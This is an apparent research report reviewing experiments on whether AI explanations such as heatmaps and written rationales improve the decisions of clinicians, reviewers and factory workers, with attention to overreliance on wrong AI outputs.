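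The weakest studies found the largest benefits from explanations. Common problems included dropping participants after assigning them to groups and unclear procedures for making those assignments. When Haag removed the four studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero. The true average effect could be very small or zero, but it is unlikely to be large. Even an effect of 0.16, the top of the main interval, would move a median performer only to the 56th percentile.

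More evidence has made the estimate more precise without changing it. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covered only 14 papers and also found a gain of 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions was statistically significant on its own, but the intervals for the other two were so wide that either could be just as good. In the 2024 analysis, similar cases (0.18) and counterfactuals (0.17) had larger effects than feature attributions (0.06). These rankings are too unstable to guide a hospital's or plant's choice of technique.

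Results varied much more between experiments than the average suggests. In one experiment Haag summarizes, heatmaps helped visitors to an art festival judge whether mushrooms were edible. In another, LIME scores led people to rely too much on wrong predictions about loans, and these people did worse than those who saw only the predictions. Haag thinks an explanation helps when its form suits the mental work the task requires, but too few studies reported the details needed to test this.

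### What the experiments leave out

Haag's analysis counted each decision as right or wrong, and many of the tasks offered only two answers. For example, people judged whether a hotel review was fake, whether a borrower would repay a loan, or whether an online comment was toxic. An operator often has more options, such as watching a pump for another day or ordering a different scan.

Most of these tasks also needed no professional training, and Haag did not estimate the effect for experts separately. In one article, Gombolay and colleagues tested neurological diagnosis with both the general public and a medical group, and found that explanations did not consistently improve accuracy. Professional operators could benefit more or less than the average participant. An engineer can recognise a nonsensical explanation that a layperson would accept, but may also need less help with the case.

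The analysis measured only accuracy, so an explanation that halved the time spent on each alarm without changing any decisions would count as having no effect, even though a security team might find it extremely useful.

### How a gain can hide a loss

Explanations can also make people's decisions more accurate overall while making people worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. People who see only its answers accept 90% of the right ones and reject 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers but reject only 30% of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the correct decision, so explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 860 to 885, even though people catch only 30 of the AI's errors instead of 50.

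| | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 900 | 810 | 855 |
| AI errors caught, out of 100 | 50 | 30 |
| **Correct decisions, out of 1,000** | **860** | **885** |

A study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement from 86% to 88.5%. But with explanations, people accepted 70 AI errors instead of 50, and they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accepted 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. With explanations, they accepted 95% and 70%, a gap of 25 points.

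Accuracy still rises because the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of right answers that people accept, and *c* the share of errors that they catch, then

$$\text{share of correct decisions} = a\,r + (1-a)\,c$$

The same changes in *r* and *c* would cancel out if the AI were right 80% of the time, and would lower decision accuracy from 74% to 69% if it were right 60% of the time. People behave identically in all three cases, so an experiment's result can depend heavily on how accurate its AI is.

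Whether explanations are worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With explanations, people in the example reject 45 fewer right answers but accept 20 more wrong ones. Explanations therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. At an oil refinery, accepting a false "all clear" about a flooding furnace could be far more harmful than that.

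Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment on identifying wild bees. According to Haag's summary, showing people similar images improved their accuracy, but they also tended to trust the AI blindly.

### When people and AI do worse than AI alone

In the example, someone who accepted every answer would make 900 correct decisions, more than either group. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

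The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks had better results. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

To beat the AI, people have to catch more of its errors than they introduce by rejecting its right answers. In the example, people without explanations catch 50 errors but reject 90 right answers, so they make 40 fewer correct decisions than the AI. With explanations, they catch 30 errors and reject 45 right answers, so they make only 15 fewer. Explanations narrow the gap by making people defer more often. If people always deferred, the gap would close, but they would catch no errors, and catching errors is a large part of why organisations want an operator.

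### Three accounts of reliance

Explanations may persuade people even when the AI is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw explanations, such as highlighted words. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

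In an appendix, Haag credits the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study with improving accuracy over the AI alone. But Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations had not improved the teams' performance, and Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) read the result the same way in *Quality Without Usefulness*.

If explanations affect decisions only by persuading people to follow the AI, they should increase accuracy when the AI is usually right and reduce it when the AI is often wrong. This could explain the small average gain and some of the variation between experiments.

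Another account is that people check explanations when checking takes little enough effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. In an easy maze, an explanation saved little effort because people could easily find the exit themselves. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests people were weighing the effort of checking against the reward.

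Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* applies this reasoning to an earlier reading comprehension experiment, in which people tended to accept the AI's answer. Vasconcelos was not surprised, because checking the AI's summary and explanation was as much work as reading the passage.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only if it lets the user verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. Most feature attributions don't let the user verify the answer, because they only describe what influenced the model. An engineer who learns that temperature contributed 0.20 to a pump's risk score still doesn't know whether the pump is failing.

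A radiologist can read a heatmap in a second, but reading it more carefully may not reveal whether the diagnosis is correct. A shorter or clearer explanation of this kind would save time without helping the radiologist catch errors. By contrast, a security analyst can repeat a log search that supposedly found 286 failed logins, and may reject the alarm's explanation if the logins are not there.

One experiment in Haag's analysis supports Fok and Weld. Buçinca and colleagues asked people whether a meal's fat content exceeded a threshold, and showed some of them example meals along with the AI's answer. The examples helped people detect the AI's errors, probably because they gave people evidence about fat to compare with the meal they were judging. Examples are not always enough, though, because the bee experiment shows that people with useful evidence can still defer to the AI.

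The three accounts are compatible. People may use an explanation to catch errors when it contains evidence that can settle the question and that evidence is easy to check. When either condition is missing, a convincing explanation may just make them more likely to agree with the AI. Testing this properly would require experiments that separately vary the AI's correctness, the effort of checking and the usefulness of the evidence.

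### Reviewers and written reasons

Language models can produce a convincing reason for almost any answer, so they are useful for testing persuasion. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on an experiment in which reviewers screened entries to a 2024 health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social enterprises. Reasons generated by a language model made the reviewers less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

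For *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues recruited 72 experts and 156 community reviewers to decide which of 48 entries should advance. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with written reasons.

When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, such as a factual requirement, adding reasons did not change how often reviewers followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, which depended on opinion, reviewers followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a reviewer can check a factual claim against the entry but not a matter of taste.

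Reviewers who clicked more while considering an objective recommendation to fail were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had seen reasons for it. Closer attention may have made them more sceptical, or those who already doubted the recommendation may have looked more closely.

The team's later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), analyses 3,002 decisions. Reviewers made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, but adding reasons to the recommendations did not improve decisions further. According to the 2026 version that Wright describes, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Reviewers who saw reasons rejected substantially more of the ideas that an expert panel wanted to advance.

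Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that that panel had four members. The study therefore measured agreement with four experts' opinions, and it can't show which rejected ideas would have succeeded. GPT-4's reasons also were not meant to describe its internal workings, so the results apply more to written rationales than to sensor scores or heatmaps.

Other experiments from 2026 also suggest that written explanations mainly increase agreement with the AI. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a large preregistered experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Adding written explanations to the AI's prediction did not meaningfully change accuracy, but people relied on the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

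SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes research by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation, but 37.5% when they saw only its estimated chance of being right. This large gap could partly reflect chance, because in a revised version of Cohen's paper the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

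In *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026), people accepted more of a language model's answers, right or wrong, when they saw its reasoning or a justification written after the answer. They got better at telling which answers were correct only when they saw arguments both for and against the answer.

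## Do explanations help clinicians?

In studies, adding an explanation to an AI's answer usually raises clinicians' accuracy very little, and clinicians seldom get better at noticing that the AI is wrong. Yet they tend to like explanations and say that they understand them. They should also be able to use explanations better than the volunteers in most of the experiments above, because they know the subject. A radiologist, for example, knows where pneumonia appears and can see at once that a heatmap has highlighted a shoulder.

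### What 51 imaging studies measured

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies. Most were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and 37 of the 51 tested feature attributions, usually heatmaps. For each outcome, the table covers only the studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Benefit | Mixed | No effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
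| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness, as clinicians rated it | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The favorable result for decisions doesn't measure the effect of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues accepted studies whose baseline was either AI without explanations or no AI, so much of the benefit may come from the AI's answers. They count one experiment with neurosurgeons as a success even though nearly all of the improvement came before the surgeons saw an explanation.

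The results for understanding and trust rely heavily on clinicians' self-reports. In one of the reviewed studies, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often understood less than they thought. Trust ratings may partly reflect whether the AI agreed with the clinician. In a breast-cancer experiment described below, the correlation between trusting the AI's suggestions and agreeing with them was 0.85.

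Only 8 of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias by the reviewers' standards, which penalised small samples. None followed clinicians over time, and almost none measured patient outcomes.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, also found mixed results. It identified 53 studies that dealt with explanations or with showing the AI's uncertainty. Of these, 38 found benefits and 22 found that some formats made the work harder or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much, so at least seven found both.

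### Adding an explanation to the AI's answer

The neurosurgery experiment separates the effect of the AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons judged the scans alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap explaining it. The researchers had chosen the heatmap technique, SmoothGrad, from 16 candidates because it accurately reflected the model's decision process.

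The surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, close to the AI's own 88.0% in testing. Adding the heatmap raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. If every surgeon graded every scan, it amounts to about seven more correct grades out of 875.

Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the decisions surgeons changed after seeing an explanation were changed for the worse. If every change either fixed or introduced an error, about 18 changes would produce a net gain of seven correct grades. By that estimate, surgeons kept about 98% of their grades after seeing the heatmaps.

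Chanda and colleagues (2024) ran a similar three-stage experiment with dermatologists who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their system pointed out the features behind each diagnosis in terms dermatologists use. With these explanations, the dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than when they saw only its answer, but they were not significantly more accurate.

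More detail made decisions worse in the breast-cancer experiment. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without AI, then ten with each of four displays. The AI was right 81% of the time in testing. The figures below come from the paper's statistical model, and the times are relative to the simplest display.

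| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | How understandable, out of 5 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 73.6% | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| Probabilities added | 74.1% | 2.9 | 1.21 |
| Tumour location added | 66.3% | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| Location split by confidence | 66.8% | 2.7 | 1.55 |

Showing the tumour's location cut accuracy by about seven percentage points, and both drops were statistically significant. The last display was also significantly slower and harder to understand than the answer alone. Trust barely changed between displays, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the problem.

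Every participant saw the simplest display first and the most detailed one last, so tiredness or a harder set of images could account for part of the decline. A tumour's estimated location, like the marks on the English X-rays, also only arguably counts as an explanation. So the experiment is better evidence about cluttered displays than about explanations in general.

In some comparisons, clinicians did better with explained AI than with AI alone. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions had a balanced accuracy of 83.8% with explained AI and 79.1% with unexplained AI. The neurosurgeons, dermatologists and breast-cancer clinicians showed no such gain. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a small experiment in which adding colour-coded heatmaps to AI predictions did not help 16 orthopaedic readers more than the predictions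 alone.

### How far clinicians follow a wrong answer

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured automation bias when an AI gave no explanations. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested score on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and made some suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct score about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

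These readers could have ignored the AI and judged the image themselves, but many, including specialists, did not. Sánchez (2026) warns in *Augmentation or erosion?* that such evidence comes from simulated reading, where nobody's health depends on the answer. But the drop is so large that even a partial remedy would be valuable.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by biased AI. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. All of them saw an AI's ratings for some patients, and a randomly chosen half also saw heatmaps on the X-rays as explanations.

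The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Clinicians working without AI were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI shown | Accuracy with ratings only | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

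With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 percentage points, but the margins of error for the gains with and without heatmaps overlap heavily. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points clinicians had lost. This difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit, but they make it unlikely that heatmaps could undo the whole loss.

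The heatmaps showed that the model was using bones to diagnose a lung disease, which is roughly what an auditor would want to know. Jabbour's interpretation is that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A busy doctor may take a coloured area as a place to look for disease rather than as a warning about the model. Heatmaps also failed to make people clearly reject the faulty model in the dog-breed experiment.

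Other attempts to reduce overreliance with heatmaps have failed. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result cannot be due to a poor explanation technique.

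*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten clinicians used several kinds of explanation for an AI's predictions of whether patients needed hospital admission. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases where its prediction was deliberately wrong. This figure covers every explanation format, so it shows that explanations did not prevent overreliance, but it cannot show whether they caused it.

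### Boxes and typical examples

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in a randomised experiment published in *Radiology*. The 220 American physicians who took part, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right six times and wrong twice. Half of the physicians saw a box marking the part of the X-ray that the advice was based on. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The researchers call these explanations "local" and "global", but by this report's definitions the typical X-ray is closer to a similar case, since it also concerns a single diagnosis.

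| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| All cases, with the AI right 75% of the time | 75.5% | 70.5% |

The boxes helped only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could easily be chance, and the experiment had few such cases. Physicians spent less time on advice that came with a box and settled on the AI's answer sooner, whether or not it was correct. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust", which means relying on the AI without verifying it.

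Physicians with the boxes were more accurate overall, but they showed no sign of being better at spotting mistakes in the advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians with either kind of explanation got about three quarters of the cases wrong. Nobody in this experiment saw the advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

### Tests with only correct advice

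Explanations can look safe in an experiment where the AI is never wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared advice with and without marks on the image, and found that physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited from the advice with marks. All the advice was accurate, so a physician who agreed with everything would have got a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, an experiment on diagnosing strep throat by video, has the same weakness, which the paper acknowledges.

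The explanation can also be right or wrong independently of the answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that explanations helped clinicians when a correct answer came with correct reasons or a wrong answer came with visibly faulty ones. Inaccurate reasons for a correct answer made them perform worse, and correct statements alongside a wrong answer misled them into agreeing with it.

An AI might correctly point out an enlarged heart on an X-ray but wrongly conclude that the patient has heart failure. A doctor who checks the X-ray will see that the heart is enlarged and may accept the diagnosis too. To help reveal errors, an explanation has to look less convincing when the answer is wrong, and most explanation techniques don't ensure this.

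### Sepsis

Explanations in intensive care usually concern laboratory values and vital signs rather than images. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and doctors have to decide how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. The best dose is often uncertain, so doctors cannot check an AI recommendation against an obvious answer.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which intensive-care doctors chose two doses for each of a series of patients on a computer. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with feature scores to explain it. The AI's recommendations influenced the doses, but adding the scores did not increase that influence. Doctors who said the explanations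 were useful were no more likely than the others to have been influenced by them.

A later experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested whether doctors examine an AI's explanations more closely when its advice is unsafe. Physicians treated six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward, with a mannequin they could examine and an experimenter playing the nurse. Some of the AI's dose recommendations were unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues reported, based on eye tracking, that the physicians paid no more visual attention to the explanations in those cases.

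A doctor who only glances at the explanation, whether the advice is good or bad, is unlikely to catch bad advice that way, which seriously weakens the case for explanations as a safety check. The doctor might still reject an unsafe dose because it looks wrong for the patient, but the explanation would not have contributed to that decision.

The models behind sepsis alarms can themselves be inaccurate. Sánchez cites an independent test in which a sepsis model already used in hospitals had an AUC of only 0.63, not far above the 0.50 of guessing. An explanation that persuaded doctors to follow more of these alarms could easily waste their time.

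### In a working emergency department

Only 4 of the 51 imaging studies took place in real or nearly real patient care. The best known is *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), in which emergency physicians in San Diego received software that coloured chest X-rays by the probability of pneumonia. Ud Din and colleagues report that the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, and treat this as an important warning about laboratory results.

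That summary is probably too strong. Carlile and colleagues asked physicians about 202 of the X-rays as they worked, and in about 20% of the replies the physicians said the software had affected a clinical decision. The researchers set out to describe their first experiences with the tool during the first wave of the pandemic, not to measure accuracy with and without it. The colours showed the model's estimate for each part of the lung, so they were closer to a detailed answer than to an explanation of one.

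Another study in real care had a better result. Ud Din and colleagues report that diagnoses improved significantly at three hospitals using software that explains its grading of narrowed neck arteries during an ultrasound scan. In the obstetric ultrasound study discussed earlier, researchers mainly examined whether clinicians found the explanations useful. There are too few studies in real care to tell how well the laboratory findings apply to ordinary hospital work.

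### Expertise

Less experienced clinicians can benefit more from good advice and be misled more by bad advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Clinicians can easily check the evidence by reading the underlined sentences. The 21 participants, about half of them still in training, each assessed two children with the software and two without it.

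| Accuracy with the software | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 69% | 0% |
| Fully trained clinicians | 56% | 67% |

When the software was wrong, the trainees never reached the correct diagnosis. They could check its evidence but lacked the knowledge to judge what it meant. The trained clinicians did about as well whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study included only 42 decisions with the software, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the pattern fits the mammography experiment.

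Prinster and colleagues found that when the AI was right, boxes helped non-radiologists more than typical X-rays did only if the AI reported high confidence, whereas they helped radiologists more only if it reported low confidence. Radiologists may need help mainly with doubtful cases, and others may not know what to do with a vague box and an uncertain diagnosis, but the experiment did not test these reasons.

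### The accuracy of the model

An explanation cannot add much if the AI is more accurate than the clinician and the clinician already follows its advice. The neurosurgeons gained about five points from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Adding a heatmap could help further only if it led surgeons to notice the AI's remaining errors or to accept correct advice they had rejected.

Resisting the AI's advice matters more when the model is poor. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested a model for arm and hand X-rays. It had worked well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in their experiment. The 94 participants were radiographers, who take and sometimes interpret X-rays, and radiography students. They judged each image before and after seeing a heatmap, and later saw the AI's diagnosis with its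 confidence.

In a study by Rainey and colleagues, feedback from an AI improved participants' accuracy when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, and it did not help students read X-rays that showed an abnormality. Participants also trusted the AI less by the end. This was sensible, since the AI was wrong 43% of the time, but it would have counted as a failure if success had been measured by rising trust. The study compared participants' readings after the feedback with their own first readings, so the improvement may partly come from looking at the image a second time.

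### The kind of explanation

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases, counterfactuals and medical concepts show more promise than heatmaps. In one reviewed experiment with 16 clinicians, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Comparing cases may make a clinician think about the diagnosis, whereas a heatmap is easy to look at without thinking. Some of these studies also used interfaces designed to make clinicians work harder, so the examples may not be the only cause of any improvement.

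There is little other evidence for this ranking. The largest supporting study found that counterfactual images scored higher than heatmaps for trust and satisfaction, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. Among studies of clinicians, the clearest contrast is in prostate MRI. Two studies of 10 radiologists each found that heatmap-style explanations were unpopular or did not improve detection, while a study of 7 radiologists reported better scoring with interactive concepts. These studies differed in more than the type of explanation, and seven radiologists are too few to settle the question.

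In Prinster and colleagues' study, physicians who saw typical X-rays were less accurate than those who saw boxes when the AI's advice was correct, which also complicates the ranking. A typical X-ray shows what a disease can look like but gives little help in finding it in the patient. A mark on the image may be more useful when the task depends on locating a small abnormality.

An explanation can also help clinicians catch one kind of error but not another. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to work out how far cancer had spread. Explanations of individual tumour sites let them check whether the AI had identified each site correctly, but not how it had combined the sites into an overall stage. They most trusted a display that followed clinical reasoning more closely, though it took more effort to read.

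Written explanations vary in a similar way. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from a language model: its standard output, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* found that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use such lists all the time. Perhaps physicians can check each step of the reasoning for mistakes, while a familiar list mostly makes the answer look professional. Each group had only about 25 people, so the result needs repeating.

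### Time

Explanations can draw clinicians' attention away from the image. In the breast-cancer experiment, clinicians took 55% longer per image with the most detailed display than with the answer alone, and they were less accurate. They worked faster with Prinster and colleagues' boxes than with typical X-rays, but partly because they checked less.

Ophthalmologists face the same trade-off when they diagnose and treat patients, and *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) investigates how explanations affect both their efficiency and their accuracy. Of the 73 diagnostic studies with measurable outcomes in Strong and colleagues' review, only 9 used time or efficiency as the main measure, while 39 used accuracy. Hospitals therefore have little evidence on whether clinicians would do better to spend the time it takes to read an explanation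 looking at the patient's scan again.

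## Do explanations help factory workers and control-room operators?

The strongest evidence that explanations can improve decisions comes from a factory that makes circuit boards. Workers there found more defects and rejected fewer good boards when they saw a heatmap along with the AI's score. The evidence from control rooms is much weaker and consists mostly of ratings and interviews.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

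Julian Senoner and colleagues ran the factory experiment in 2021 at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. They report it in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, along with the lung-lesion experiment mentioned earlier. The factory analysis covers 48 employees, who each sorted photographs of 200 circuit boards as faultless or defective. Twenty-eight boards were defective, with a component missing, wrong or faulty. Workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and could compare each photograph with one of a faultless board.

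An AI program gave each board a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. They randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Both groups saw the same scores, so the comparison tested the effect of adding the heatmap.

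In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. They too saw either a score alone or a score with a heatmap. In total, the factory workers made 9,600 checks and the radiologists 5,650.

Someone who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time, so the researchers used a measure that gives defective and faultless boards equal weight:

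$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{defective boards rejected}}{\text{all defective boards}} + \frac{\text{faultless boards approved}}{\text{all faultless boards}}\right)$$

Approving everything scores only 50% on this measure.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
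| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3), without slowing either group down. These gains are roughly 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations, far above the 0.09 average Haag found across experiments.

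### Where the gains came from

As the researchers had predicted, heatmaps led the factory workers to accept more of the AI's correct outputs and reject more of its wrong ones. Judging by the AI's published scores, it was wrong on only 5 of the 200 boards, so catching more of its errors could not improve the results much. On average, the heatmaps led each worker to accept about ten more correct outputs and catch about half an error more.

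With heatmaps, the radiologists accepted more of the AI's right outputs, but also more of its wrong ones. Without heatmaps, they accepted 72% of right outputs and 42% of wrong ones. Heatmaps widened this gap from 30 to 33 percentage points, so the radiologists became only slightly better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Most of their gain came from agreeing with the AI more often, which helped because it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

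Neither experiment shows much about how people would respond to other AI errors, because everyone in the factory saw the same five mistakes, and so did all the radiologists. The workers' improvement in catching errors was statistically significant, but the test accounts for differences between workers, not between boards. Five less visible errors might have produced a different result.

### Did people beat the AI?

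Readers can also use the published rates to estimate how many mistakes an average participant made and compare that with the number they would have made by always following the AI's score.

| | Defects missed, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 | Lesions missed, of 7 | Healthy X-rays flagged, of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| People with the score | 5.0 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
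| People with the score and heatmap | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9.8 |

Siemens workers who judged boards with only the AI's score made more mistakes than the AI did alone. Workers with heatmaps missed about as many defects as the AI but rejected fewer good boards. Their balanced accuracy averaged 96.3%, compared with 95.6% for the AI, and 73.1% of them beat it. People working with AI seldom do better than the AI alone when it is this accurate, so even a small lead is notable.

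With heatmaps, the radiologists had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, slightly above the AI's 82.2%, even though they made about ten mistakes each and the AI made five. They scored higher because only seven X-rays had lesions, so missing one lowers balanced accuracy as much as about six false alarms do. The radiologists' mistakes were less harmful overall than the AI's only if a missed lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

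Many doctors would accept that tradeoff, but lesions are much rarer in ordinary practice than the 14% in this experiment. If 1% of X-rays had lesions and the error rates stayed the same, radiologists with heatmaps would raise about 80 more false alarms than the AI for each extra lesion they found. But they would probably flag fewer X-rays if they expected fewer lesions.

### Why heatmaps suit circuit boards

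A worker can check a circuit-board heatmap at a glance. With only a low score, the worker would have to search the whole board for a defect that might not exist. The heatmap reduces the search to one or two places, and the reference photograph shows what should be there. The worker can then see the gap if a component is missing, or dismiss the alarm if the highlighted part looks normal. Fok and Weld expect this kind of explanation to help because it leads the worker to evidence that shows whether the alarm is correct.

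People seem to need little expertise to benefit from heatmaps. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the Siemens workers.

X-rays are harder to check. A radiologist can look at the right spot and still not know whether a faint shadow is a lesion, and there is no picture of the same patient's lungs without the shadow to compare it with. This may be why heatmaps helped the radiologists less and did not help them catch the AI's errors, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

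The heatmap also showed workers where the suspected defect was, which the score did not. A plain box around the same spot might have worked just as well, even if it revealed nothing more about how the AI reached its score. A third group given boxes would have tested this. A factory manager may not care whether the location or the explanation helped, but not knowing makes the result weaker evidence for explanations that give reasons without a location.

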